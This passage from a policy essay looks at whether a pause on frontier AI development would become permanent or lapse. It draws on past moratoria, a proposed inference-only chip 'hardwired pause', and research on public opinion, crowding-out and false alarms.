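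Another sceptic drew a similar lesson from nuclear power. In his view, a regulator whose whole job is to prevent accidents has no incentive to approve anything, so a body created to oversee an AI pause would make the pause permanent. This is plausible, but nuclear power is weaker evidence for it than he suggests. US nuclear capacity has been nearly flat since about 1990, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved new reactors at several sites in the 2010s that companies then chose not to build, mostly because of the cost. Legislators can also change a regulator's incentives. In 2024 Congress told the commission to rewrite its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

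### Switzerland's five extensions

On 27 November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops. The government and parliament had opposed it, according to Bluewin's *Neue Initiative will Gentech-Fleisch verbieten*. The ban was due to end on 27 November 2010 but is still in force. Buhl's *EU lockert Gentechnik-Regeln* reports four extensions, but the dates in the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements* and the Swiss biosafety committee (SECB)'s *Marketing of genetically modified organisms* imply five.

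| Extended to | What officials said or were waiting for |
| --- | --- |
| 2013 | The end of a national research programme |
| 2017 | Parliament renewed it during its debates on farm policy |
| 2021 | Doubts about growing modified and conventional crops near one another |
| 2025 | Rules for gene-edited plants |
| 2030 | A replacement law that was not ready |

Supporters of the ban said in 2005 that it would give scientists time to study the crops, and the research programme began that December. Its final report was due in mid-2012, after the ban would have expired, so the Swiss government asked for a first extension of three years, according to its *GMO-free agriculture*.

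The researchers announced in August 2012 that the crops posed no risk to health or the environment, but this did not end the ban. In February, before the results were out, 121 of the 200 members of the lower house had signed a motion to extend it until 2017. A newspaper that questioned party leaders the day after the report found that even those on the right favoured an extension, according to TagesWoche's *Scientists’ findings don’t satisfy politicians*. Greenpeace complained that the programme had reviewed other people's studies of health effects instead of doing its own.

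Farmers had little reason to object to the ban. They did not oppose genetically modified crops in principle, but the researchers had called the economic benefit "modest", as Swissinfo's *Farmers say Switzerland isn’t ready for GM plants* reports. Only about a quarter of consumers said they would eat such food. The ban also allowed scientists to run field trials and companies to apply to sell imported modified food and animal feed.

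By the fifth extension, politicians were renewing the ban partly to avoid the consequences of letting it end. Parliament had asked for a draft law on gene editing by mid-2024, and the government was late. A parliamentary committee feared a "legal vacuum" if the ban expired first, as Swissinfo reported, and proposed extending it by two years. The government argued for five. The lower house agreed with the government by 153 votes to 42, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years* (2025). The ban would end unless parliament extended it, but parliament could not comfortably let it end without first passing a new law.

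It is less clear that the 2005 vote caused all this. In 2015 more than half of the European Union's member states opted out of growing modified crops without having held a referendum like Switzerland's. The public distrusted the crops in all these countries, and Switzerland might well have restricted them without the vote. The vote probably had more influence on the form of the restriction, a complete ban that parliament reconsiders every few years, than on whether there was one.

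The ban is now under more pressure. In April 2026 EU ministers backed a law that would treat plants with minor gene edits like ordinary varieties, and EU farmers might be able to grow them from 2028. Buhl notes that the two largest Swiss supermarket chains, which had avoided selling modified food, now belong to an association that supports gene-edited plants. But in February 2026 opponents submitted what they said were more than 133,000 signatures for a popular vote on stricter rules.

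### A three-month moratorium and a twelve-year exit

Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium on Germany's oldest nuclear reactors on 14 March 2011, three days after the earthquake that led to the Fukushima disaster. Seven reactors had to stay shut while officials reviewed safety. On 30 June the lower house of parliament voted to close those seven and an eighth permanently, and to close the other nine in stages by the end of 2022. The last three closed on 15 April 2023, a few months late because of an energy crisis.

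The review gave no strong reason for this. In May 2011 the official reactor safety commission found German plants better protected than Fukushima against floods and power failures. A separate ethics commission recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. As in Switzerland, nobody had said beforehand what result would end the halt, so the safety commission's fairly reassuring report did not settle whether to end it.

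But Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002. Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only in late 2010, against strong opposition. The moratorium therefore interrupted a policy less than six months old, and the final law roughly restored the earlier timetable. The anti-nuclear movement can explain the 2002 law, the moratorium and the final exit. Still, the moratorium probably made the exit easier. It ran out in June, before the new law took effect in August, and no company restarted a reactor in between. Someone would have had to defend a restart in public.

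### Bans on face recognition that lasted and bans that did not

On 10 June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon barred police from using its face-recognition software for one year. It hoped that Congress would use the year to write rules. Congress did not, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the halt until further notice. Sales to police were a tiny part of Amazon's business, and resuming them would have revived the criticism that had led to the halt.

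Two public bans from the same period ended within two years. New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, with murders rising and the police short of officers, the city council allowed it again for investigating violent crime. Virginia banned local police from using the technology from 1 July 2021, except where state law expressly authorised it. Legislators passed such a law the following year, allowing police to use it for listed purposes from 1 July 2022.

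Neither ban had an end date, so politicians had to act to lift them. They did so within two years because police departments wanted the technology, could point to crimes it might help solve, and dealt with the same politicians regularly. Both places still had rules afterward, which fits Higgs's ratchet. Virginia, for example, set a minimum standard of accuracy.

### Data centres and the time needed to write rules

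Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their demand for land and electricity. It ended the halt in January 2022, and that July it invited companies to compete for a limited amount of new capacity under strict efficiency requirements. Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped new data centres in July 2019. They let building resume in 2020 in chosen areas, with limits on power. In both cases officials had stopped construction to gain time to write rules, and they could decide when the rules were ready.

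Many American towns and counties have recently done the same. DeKalb County in Georgia extended a 2025 halt into June 2026 while it worked on its planning rules. Early in 2026, legislators in New York proposed a statewide halt of at least three years.

Local halts often have to end soon, even if the concerns behind them haven't been resolved. In California, a city's emergency halt on a type of building lasts 45 days unless the council extends it by a four-fifths vote, and the total can't exceed two years. A company that doesn't expect to persuade such a city can wait for the halt to end or build in the next county. These halts also slow AI only slightly as long as other places welcome data centres.

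### What separates the halts that lasted

| Halt | If nobody acted | Who lost most | What was supposed to end it | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swiss crops, 2005 | It ended | Seed companies and plant researchers | Research, later new rules | Five extensions |
| German reactors, 2011 | It ended | A few power companies | A safety review | Permanent closure |
| Amazon, 2020 | It ended | Police forces | A law from Congress | Open-ended halt |
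| Amsterdam, 2019 | It ended | Data-centre companies | New planning rules | Limited building after a year |
| Singapore, 2019 | It continued | Data-centre companies | New terms for approval | Limited building after about three years |
| New Orleans, 2020 | It continued | City police | Nothing stated | Limited use after 19 months |
| Virginia, 2021 | It continued | Local police | A state law allowing use | Limited use after a year |

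In these cases, the legal default was a poor predictor of how long a halt lasted. Three of the four halts that were set to expire continued, while all three that were set to continue until someone ended them were over within about three years. Seven well-known cases can't establish a rule, and halts that expired quietly are less likely to become well known. But these cases suggest that an end date does little to prevent an indefinite halt, and that a halt without one can still be short.

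The police bans and the data-centre halts ended partly because the burden fell on a few groups. In Switzerland the losses were small, and most farmers did not feel them. Germany is the exception. A few power companies lost a great deal, fought in court and eventually won about €2.4 billion in compensation, but public opposition was too strong for them to save their reactors.

Whether a halt lapses or is renewed may depend most on the conditions for ending it. Officials in Amsterdam and Singapore had set themselves a task that they could finish. Amazon and the Swiss government were waiting for things they could not bring about. Amazon was waiting for Congress, and the Swiss government said in 2016 that it would prepare for cultivation if consumers came to accept the crops and farmers showed real interest. An AI pause that lasts until companies prove AI safe would have a similar condition,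 so there is more reason to fear that it would be indefinite than there is for a pause that lasts until an agency has hired inspectors and published its tests.

Some recent AI proposals include conditions for ending the limits they would impose. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that companies would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, he did not say where the first limit should be. The milestone would also have to be specified before anyone could tell whether companies had reached it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* presents a temporary pause as a stopgap until the government has measures that would let training resume. During the pause, companies could, for example,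 be required to use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. The pause would resemble the halts in Amsterdam and Singapore because the people who imposed it would also write the rules that ended it.

### The pressure to resume AI training

AI is worth far more than modified maize was to Swiss farmers, so pressure to end a halt would start almost at once. When several AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Nvidia's shares fell 3% and Intel's 6% on the next trading day, according to the L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). By then, OpenAI had resumed training after a pause that summer.

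*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that companies will be unable to slow down because of investors' money. It cites an estimate that Anthropic alone agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power over the eleven months to August 2026, and many of these commitments run for years. Investors have priced them on the assumption that development will be fast. The paper suggests, as one remedy, a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop work, followed later by a law. Executives could then not end a pause merely because it had become expensive.

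The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* also lists competition with China and AI companies' planned share sales as obstacles to a slowdown. But OpenAI has postponed its share sale, so a company can delay one when it wants to.

Companies that sell AI may feel less pressure to end a pause than those that sell chips. Analysts told the L.A. Times that AI companies could keep serving customers with existing models during a pause in training, and one expected no "material slowdown" in growth. If so, an AI company might tolerate a joint pause for some time, whereas a chip maker would lose orders as soon as its customers stopped expanding. These pressures make a pause less likely to become permanent through neglect. Police forces regained face recognition within two years, with much less money than AI companies have.

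### Chips that can run models but not train them

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" that would be physically difficult to reverse. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a question. Training also requires a chip to repeatedly calculate how the numbers inside the model should change, and then change them. An inference-only chip could lack the operations needed for this, or could have the numbers of one approved model built permanently into its circuits.

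Three of the researchers, Barry Eichengreen, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, summarise the plan in the Mint article *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Governments would register the existing training chips and monitor their use, then phase them out as the new chips arrived. Researchers could still use some training chips for declared and open work in internationally governed "scientific preserves". The three think such a pause could last a decade or more.

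Like the proposal for US and Chinese inspectors, this plan relies on only a few firms making advanced chips. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and one German firm makes the mirrors those machines need. Cheating on a useful scale would also be hard to hide. Fithian told Nautilus that training GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months. He admitted that the tools for checking how existing chips are used still need work.

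The plan would change both the politics and the engineering of ending a pause. After an ordinary pause, companies can immediately restart training with all the chips they have accumulated. After several years of a hardwired pause, they would have few training chips left, and factories would need time to make more. A new government could repeal the law in a week, but regaining the old training capacity would take years. The slow restart would also reduce the sudden jump in capability that might make officials afraid to end a pause.

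It would also give some companies a reason to defend the pause. A chip built for one model loses much of its value when a better model appears, so its makers and owners would gain if the frontier stayed where it was. Developers of the approved models would face no new rivals, and Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday warn that these developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. The chip makers who now have the most to lose from a pause would have another product to sell. These business interests could make the pause last, but they could also turn it into the indefinite halt that critics feared in 2023.

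The plan would be weakest in its first years, when large stocks of training chips would still exist, and it would fail if governments could not find most of them. Companies might also argue about what counts as training. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing time goes to the model's attempts at tasks, which is inference. Inference-only chips could do some of that work, so a cheat would need fewer training chips than the total computing suggests.

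Existing chips also become more useful as methods improve. Suppose a ban on new training chips makes training computation ten times as expensive. If the price of computing still halved every two and a half years, roughly its historical rate, cheaper hardware would cancel the increase in about eight years. If better algorithms also halved the computing needed every nine months, as one study estimated for image recognition, both trends together would cancel it in about two years. Both would probably slow during a real pause, because factories would make no new training chips and researchers could run fewer large experiments. The plan's supporters accept that its length depends on how fast training becomes more efficient.

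*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which the United States and China both obey the rules but chip production continues, so their computing power keeps growing. Each year, either country could secretly catch up with the frozen frontier and pass it in less time, even if neither had improved its models. In the paper's example, a five-year pause starting in 2035 might become too risky for both sides before it was due to end. A limit on training chips would make the time needed to catch up shrink more slowly, which is an advantage over a pause that depends on promises about how companies use the chips they have.

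The plan requires both the United States and China to take part for the full ten years. Holliday said the hardest part might be finding the political will to adopt it, but he thought that could change quickly if AI-enabled cyberattacks crippled important infrastructure. Hardware can only help preserve a decision that governments have already made, and the ten-year plan would need more agreement at the start than a six-month pause would. A short pause with a monitoring system might come first, while factories prepared to make the new chips. But if that pause expired before enough of those chips existed, companies would still own everything they needed to resume training.

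## Whether a first restriction satisfies or builds public demand

Living through a first pause may change what voters want, which politicians consider when deciding whether to renew it or begin another. Voters may feel that the problem has been dealt with and stop asking for more restrictions. Or they may find that the pause does them little harm and more readily accept a longer or stricter one. Researchers have found both reactions in studies of public spending, climate policy and road charges.

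### The public as a thermostat

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is colder than its setting and off again when the room is warm enough. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that the public responds to government policy in much the same way. In his model, demand for more policy is the gap between the level people prefer and the level they have:

R = P* − P

Here P* is the preferred level, P is the current level and R is the demand for more. If either level changes, demand changes by

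ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP

Suppose the public wants AI restrictions at 60 on a hypothetical scale from 0 to 100, and they are now at 20. Demand for more restriction is the gap between the two, or 40. A pause then raises restrictions to 35. If preferences stay the same, demand falls to 25, so people still want more but press for it less. If people find the pause bearable and come to prefer 80, demand rises to 45. A restriction therefore builds demand only if it raises the preferred level by more than it raises the current one.

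| | Preferred level | Current level | Demand for more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the pause | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| During it, preferences unchanged | 60 | 35 | 25 |
| During it, people find it bearable | 80 | 35 | 45 |
| After it ends, preferences unchanged | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| After it ends, people found it bearable | 80 | 20 | 60 |

If preferences have not changed when a pause ends, demand returns to 40. A satisfied public therefore makes it harder to extend a pause, or to pass a stricter law during one, but not to start a new one later. Demand would stay low only if people kept believing that the restriction was in force, or decided that they had wanted too much restriction.

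Wlezien tested the model on American surveys from 1977 to 1991 that asked whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. He measured demand as the percentage answering "too little" minus the percentage answering "too much". For defence, each 1% rise in the money Congress approved, after inflation, lowered this figure by about 2.7 points compared with a flat budget.

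The level of defence spending that Americans preferred also changed over time. Wlezien used their dislike of the Soviet Union to track it. He estimated that a rise of about 21 points in net dislike would have cancelled the effect of a 10% budget increase on demand within two years. Demand for defence spending also tended to grow by about 11.5 points a year if nothing else changed, so Congress could raise the budget by roughly 4% a year without reducing demand. If concern about AI is growing in a similar way, a small first restriction might only slow the growth in demand for further restrictions. These estimates are based on only 15 years of data.

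People reacted much less to social spending. A 1% rise in the total for five social programmes lowered demand by only about 0.18 points, and people mostly did not react to the budgets of individual programmes. Wlezien argues that this was because news about those budgets was harder to find. According to the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), he and Stuart Soroka later found that television and newspapers give a good signal of the direction of national policy, and that the public as a whole responds to it.

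Wlezien also found that people responded to Congress's spending decisions but showed no separate response to what agencies actually spent. The public could likewise respond to announcements of AI restrictions rather than to their results, because the announcements get far more coverage. A company that postponed a release while its researchers kept using the model might then satisfy the public as much as one that stopped its research.

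### Experiments on mild and strong measures

If people judge a first restriction accurately, their demand for more falls only by as much as the restriction moves policy towards what they want. If they overestimate it, demand falls further, which should worry advocates of stricter measures more. In the example, if the public believed restrictions had reached 55 when they were at 35, its remaining demand would be only 5.

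Six experiments published in 2019 showed how this can happen. Researchers asked people to imagine they were policymakers deciding whether to adopt a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some participants could also adopt a "nudge", a mild measure that steers people without forcing them. The nudge was to have electricity companies enrol households in a green energy plan unless they opted out. These participants could choose both measures. In the later experiments, the researchers instead varied which measure people decided on first.

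| Participants compared | Supported the tax alone, or when it came first | Supported the tax with the nudge available, or when the nudge came first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 201 people online | 70% | 55% |
| About 400 online | 72% | 63% |
| About 400 online, told the tax would raise living costs | 46% | 38% |
| About 400 online, also told of the costs | 45% | 26% |
| About 400 online, asked in different orders | 61% | 43% |
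| About 320 graduates of a public policy school, asked in different orders | 76% | 59% |
| About 380 online, asked in different orders | 70% | 60% |

Three of these differences could individually be due to chance, but all seven point the same way and the combined effect is clear. Support for the carbon tax stayed at 44% when the nudge was about retirement savings instead, so a dislike of adopting two policies can't alone explain the effect. A retirement nudge did reduce support for expanding Social Security, the US public pension system, from 59% to 41%.

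People who decided on the carbon tax first were just as willing to adopt the nudge afterwards, so the effect ran in only one direction. This gives advocates who want both a mild and a strong measure a reason to ask for the strong one first.

Either of two messages removed the effect. Support for the tax was 60% when people considered the nudge first, but 72% if the researchers also told them that the nudge would do little to reduce total emissions, and 73% if they told them that the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge. Most participants had rated the nudge about as effective as the tax or more effective, perhaps because they hoped to avoid the cost of the tax.

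Voluntary safety tests might reduce support for an AI pause in the same way, if people thought the tests were almost as effective. But these participants made hypothetical decisions within a few minutes, and none had experienced the nudge as an actual policy. The experiments are therefore better evidence about how people respond to two proposals considered together than about how they respond to a second measure years after the first.

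### When people have already done something

A study in Japan comes closer to a real sequence of one measure followed by another. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, many Japanese households saved electricity to prevent blackouts. About four years later, the political scientist Seth Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people and asked whether they would support a higher tax on carbon emissions. Half of them first ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken. The others either read a description of the energy-saving campaign or saw nothing about it (*Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, Scientific American). People who received the checklist were about 13% less likely to support the tax (Kubota, 2017, *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts*).

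*Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017) compared two groups who had lived through the same campaign, so the checklist Werfel gave one group only reminded them of what they had done. He then sent it to about 200 people who had not received it the first time, and those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most. He attributes the effect to a perception that people have already made sufficient progress. He also tested whether feeling morally good about themselves made people oppose the tax, but the result was inconclusive.

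Kubota also reports that a checklist with a single easy action did not significantly affect support, as one would expect if a trivial step doesn't look like progress. But people who ticked a box to say that they thought recycling was important were 15% less likely to support the tax. This is harder to reconcile with the first result, because they had reported no progress.

Werfel warned against celebrating every contribution by individuals and private companies, because people may conclude that government need not act. Voluntary pauses by AI companies are contributions of this kind, but the analogy is imperfect. The Japanese households in Werfel's study had made the effort themselves and could feel they had done their share, whereas most people do nothing when a company pauses.

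In *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support*, Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown (2022) studied owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. According to Landcare Research's *Crowding out*, some of the 1,846 owners first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste. This lowered their support for climate policy in farming, but was less likely to lower their support for protecting wildlife.

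*Moderating spillover* found that thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only when people read that individuals rather than industry would bear the policy's costs. Most people would expect AI companies to bear the cost of a pause, so a pause may do less to reduce support for later ones, at least until it takes away something people use.

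Raimi's 2021 review of this research, *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting a first action as a step towards a larger goal. A government could do this by announcing a pause as the first stage of a published plan. A company would be doing the opposite if it described its own pause as proof that it can be trusted to regulate itself.

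### Stockholm's road charges

Stockholm's congestion charge is the best-documented case of a restriction that became popular after it began. In 2006 the city charged drivers one to two euros, depending on the time of day, each time they crossed a boundary around its centre on a weekday. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, followed public opinion through six surveys.

The charge began against the public's wishes. The Social Democratic mayor had promised before the 2002 election not to introduce one, but her party needed the Greens' support to govern the country, and the Greens demanded a trial. Opponents called for a referendum because they expected to win it. In a second paper, *The Stockholm congestion charges*, Eliasson (2014) recalls that many supporters feared a failed trial would block the idea for many years. People who want to wait before pausing AI have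 the same fear.

The trial ran from 3 January to 31 July, and residents voted in September, when the charge had been off for several weeks. In the city, 53% voted to keep it. Some neighbouring towns held non-binding votes, and when those are included, a majority opposed it. The charge returned permanently in August 2007.

| Survey | Situation | Would vote for the charge, leaving out "don't know" |
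| --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | Trial planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006 | During the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | After the permanent return | 65% |
| 2010 | Charge established | 67% |
| 2011 | Charge established | 68% |

The surveys covered slightly different areas, but this can't explain the rise, because the city itself was only about three points more favourable than the whole county. By the end of 2013, the parties that had once opposed the charge had also agreed to raise it substantially and to charge drivers on a new bypass.

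In Stockholm, a common cause is less likely than in most cases to explain both the congestion charge trial and the later support for it. The trial came from a bargain in national politics while the public was turning against the idea, so growing enthusiasm among residents can't have produced both. Attitudes in Helsinki and Lyon, which had no such charge, resembled those in Stockholm before the trial. Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* reports that opposition in London largely disappeared once drivers had experienced a charge, while Edinburgh voted before trying one and rejected it. But Transport & Environment favours such charges, and cities willing to start one may differ from those that aren't.

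### Why support rose

Eliasson doubts that support for the congestion charge rose mainly because people saw its benefits, although traffic across the boundary fell by about 22% and congestion by 30% to 50%. People's beliefs about the effects hardly changed. By 2010 these beliefs were back to about their 2004 level, while support was much higher. Even among people who thought the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among drivers who paid often, it rose from 15% to 53%.

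This evidence is weaker because each survey questioned new people, so the "no effect" group of 2011 was not made up of the same people as the 2005 group. It was also larger than in any earlier survey. Some of its members may not have remembered the old traffic, or may have moved to Stockholm later, and may have had no particular grudge against the charge.

Eliasson discusses several other explanations:

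- People had feared crowded trains, jams on other roads and technical failures, which mostly did not happen.
- People tend to resist any change, so they first opposed introducing the charge and then opposed removing it.
- The referendum gave the charge the democratic approval that it had lacked after the mayor's broken promise.
- A new conservative government spent the revenue on a bypass, which reassured drivers, and regional politicians used it to obtain more national money.

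He thinks the best explanation is that people judge an unfamiliar measure by its resemblance to something they already have views on. During the dispute, the charge reminded them of taxes or of hostility to cars. After the referendum, it became an ordinary way to manage traffic and pay for roads. People also forgot that they had changed their minds. In 2006, 29% said they had become more positive that year, but when the survey asked in 2007 about 2006, only 13% said so.

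### A benefit that nobody can see

Drivers in Stockholm could see emptier roads within days, whereas the main benefit of an AI pause may be an accident that doesn't happen. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a serious accident in the next six months, and a pause would halve it if it works and do nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the pause is equally likely to work or not then sees six months go by without an accident. Her confidence that it works should rise only to

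0.98 / (0.98 + 0.96) = 50.5%

If an accident happens during the pause, her confidence should fall to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.04), or 33%. One accident therefore counts heavily against the pause, even though a quiet period is almost no evidence for it. The accident might still increase demand for tighter restrictions, because it would also show that AI is dangerous.

If Eliasson is right, this matters less than it seems, because support can grow even if no one becomes more convinced of the benefits. During an AI pause, people could find that existing systems still work and that they still have their jobs, just as Stockholm's drivers found that the trains still ran. That would make them less afraid of the next pause, but it wouldn't give them a reason to want one.

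Other parts of the Stockholm explanation apply poorly to an AI pause. People may defend a charge that has operated for years because it has become normal, but during a pause of a few weeks, unrestricted development remains the normal state. An AI pause also brings in no revenue to pay for roads, as the charge did. Visible benefits may not have convinced individual residents, but they probably helped win over newspapers and politicians. The share of newspaper articles favourable to the charge rose from 3% before the trial to 42% during it. The city also published almost 30 reports on the trial's effects. Organisers of an AI pause could publish the flaws that researchers found and fixed, which would give people something more definite to judge than the absence of an accident.

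### Support without pressure

People may approve of a measure without caring enough to write to a politician or change their vote. Cole, Ehret and colleagues (2022) distinguish supporting a climate policy from giving it priority, a distinction that matters because governments have limited money and time. Political scientists call the attention and importance people give an issue its salience.

A pause could raise public support for slowing AI and still reduce the pressure on politicians to slow it further. In a hypothetical example, 70% of voters support slowing AI before the pause, and a fifth of these supporters, or 14% of all voters, would change their vote over it. After the pause, support rises to 75%, but only 8% of supporters, or 6% of all voters, would still change their vote. Politicians would then feel less than half the earlier pressure. Opponents with money at stake would probably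 stay as determined as before.

Werfel's results contain a hint of this. People who received the checklist were less willing to support the tax and also less willing to call energy and the environment a top national priority. Two other possible examples are the lull in US rule-making after the 1978 ban on most CFC spray cans and the calmer public mood after the 1963 treaty that ended most above-ground nuclear tests but allowed underground ones.

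In Stockholm, public attention to the congestion charge declined while support for it rose. The share of people who answered "don't know" when asked how they would vote on it rose from 8% in 2006 to 19% in 2007 and 20% in 2010. The charge had been in the headlines almost daily for four years, then largely disappeared from the news. The loss of attention did not harm the charge, because it was already law and politicians who wanted its revenue had their own reasons to increase it. Gothenburg's politicians introduced a similar charge in 2013, against even stronger public opposition, after seeing how much national money Stockholm had obtained.

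Fading attention should damage an AI pause more than a permanent rule, because a permanent rule can survive while nobody thinks about it, but once a pause ends, someone has to campaign for the next one. Stockholm's congestion charge reached the political agenda only after environmentalists took it up as a moral cause, because the planners' argument that it would make road use more efficient had moved very few voters. The moral argument also made the charge more divisive. Advocates of a second AI pause may face the same trade-off, since the alarm that wins attention can also provoke a backlash.

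### What polls on the 2026 pauses would have to ask

Researchers can look for both reactions in polls about AI from before and after the pauses that AI companies announced in the summer and autumn of 2026. A pollster would need to have used the same wording both times, because small changes can shift the answers by several points. The pollster would also need to have asked more than one question, since a satisfied public and one that increasingly favours restrictions would answer only some questions differently.

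| Question | If the pause satisfied people | If it built demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Should government do more to slow AI? | Fewer say yes | More say yes |
| Do you approve of pausing AI training? | Little change | More say yes |
| What is the most important problem facing the country? | Fewer name AI | Could go either way |

The last question is a poor measure of salience on its own. People may stop naming AI because they think it is under control, or because prices have risen and they name those instead. It would be better to also ask people whether a candidate's position on AI would affect their vote.

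Even a well-designed survey series would not isolate the effect of a pause if a frightening event came just before it. The event would increase how much restriction people want while the pause increased how much they have, so the two effects on demand for further restriction might cancel out. Wlezien could separate these effects for defence because he had a yearly measure of how threatened Americans felt by the Soviet Union. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a regular survey question about how dangerous people think it is. If demand for regulation fell after a pause among people whose fear of AI had not changed, that would be fairly good evidence that the pause had satisfied them.

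## False alarms, costs and organised opposition

People who tolerate a first pause may still stop trusting those who called for it. If no disaster happens, supporters can credit the pause, and opponents can say there was never any danger. Those who lost money may organise against a second pause and cite the lack of a disaster as proof that the first was pointless. The person who debated pauses with Wei Dai had this kind of fruitless pause in mind.

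People disagree about whether the year 2000 computer repairs were necessary. Many old programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Engineers credit the repairs, while sceptics point to countries such as Italy that spent far less and also had few problems. A pause by every frontier AI developer would leave no such comparison, but if only one paused and its rivals continued for six months without incident, that would be evidence against the warning that prompted the pause.

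### How far trust should fall

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60% chance that a researcher has judged the danger correctly and a 40% chance that there is no danger at all. The researcher puts the chance of a disaster in the next six months at *p*, and says a pause would halve it. If she is right, the chance of a quiet pause is 1 − p/2. If there is no danger, a quiet pause is certain. By Bayes' rule, the observer's trust after a quiet pause should be

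0.6(1 − p/2) / [0.6(1 − p/2) + 0.4]

An observer who forgets that the pause reduced the danger will use 1 − p instead of 1 − p/2 and lose more trust.

| Stated chance of disaster without a pause | Trust after a quiet pause | Trust if the observer forgets the pause's effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 45.2% | 13.0% |
| 50% | 52.9% | 42.9% |
| 10% | 58.8% | 57.4% |
| 2% | 59.8% | 59.5% |

A researcher who gave a 2% chance of disaster should lose almost no trust after a quiet pause, because she also expected it to be quiet. But small losses add up, and after ten quiet pauses, each with a stated 10% chance of disaster, trust should fall to about 47%, nearly as low as after one quiet pause with a stated 90% chance.

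The last column is wrong if all developers paused, but roughly right if one company paused while rivals with equally capable models carried on, because those rivals then ran the full risk that the researcher described.

A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 2% may not persuade anyone to pause. Critics may fairly object that such an estimate can hardly ever be shown to be wrong. People may also forget the number and remember only that she predicted a disaster.

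### Evidence from tornadoes, hurricanes and icy roads

Most research on how people respond to false alarms is about weather. Researchers call it the false-alarm effect when people respond less to warnings after earlier false alarms. If the effect exists, it should show up in how Americans respond to tornado warnings, since about three in four are false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. A rise of one standard deviation in the ratio increased expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. However, they had no data on how people responded to the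 warnings.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) report telephone interviews with 804 residents, conducted within about a month of 17 weather events. Residents of counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. A ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with an estimated 18% lower odds of acting. Yet residents didn't seem to know their county's ratio. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although most of these areas had ratios above 50%, and people who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act. Only 11% of the sampled households responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge considerable caution about the result.

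A larger study did not find the effect. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and matched them to their counties' warning records. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take it. However, about 30% of the participants lived in counties where every recorded warning had been a false alarm, so there may have been too little variation to detect an effect.

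Two hurricane evacuations in 1996 provide a closer parallel to a first and second pause. South Carolina's governor ordered almost identical evacuations for Bertha and then Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reports interviews with 271 residents of two coastal towns less than two weeks after Fran. Of these, 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, the stronger storm, so the first false alarm did not stop people from leaving the second time. Asked about a future hurricane, 21% said they would stay, but only a few of them blamed the false alarms. Most had stayed both times and thought their homes were safe.

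The officials still lost credibility. Residents relied on Weather Channel forecasts and judged each storm for themselves. Among those who said that whether they left next time would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% mentioned orders from the governor or local officials. So false alarms may weaken people's trust in a source without making them ignore the danger, if they have another source they trust.

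Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from the effects of other differences between places. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had students decide whether to salt a town's roads on a series of simulated winter nights. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the details. Salting cost $1,000 of play money and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. Most of the 354 students got advice from a computer, and LeClerc varied how cautious the advice was. Some students also saw the chance of freezing. In the table, a compliance score of 1.00 means that students who got the advice made the advised choice no more often than students without it would have.

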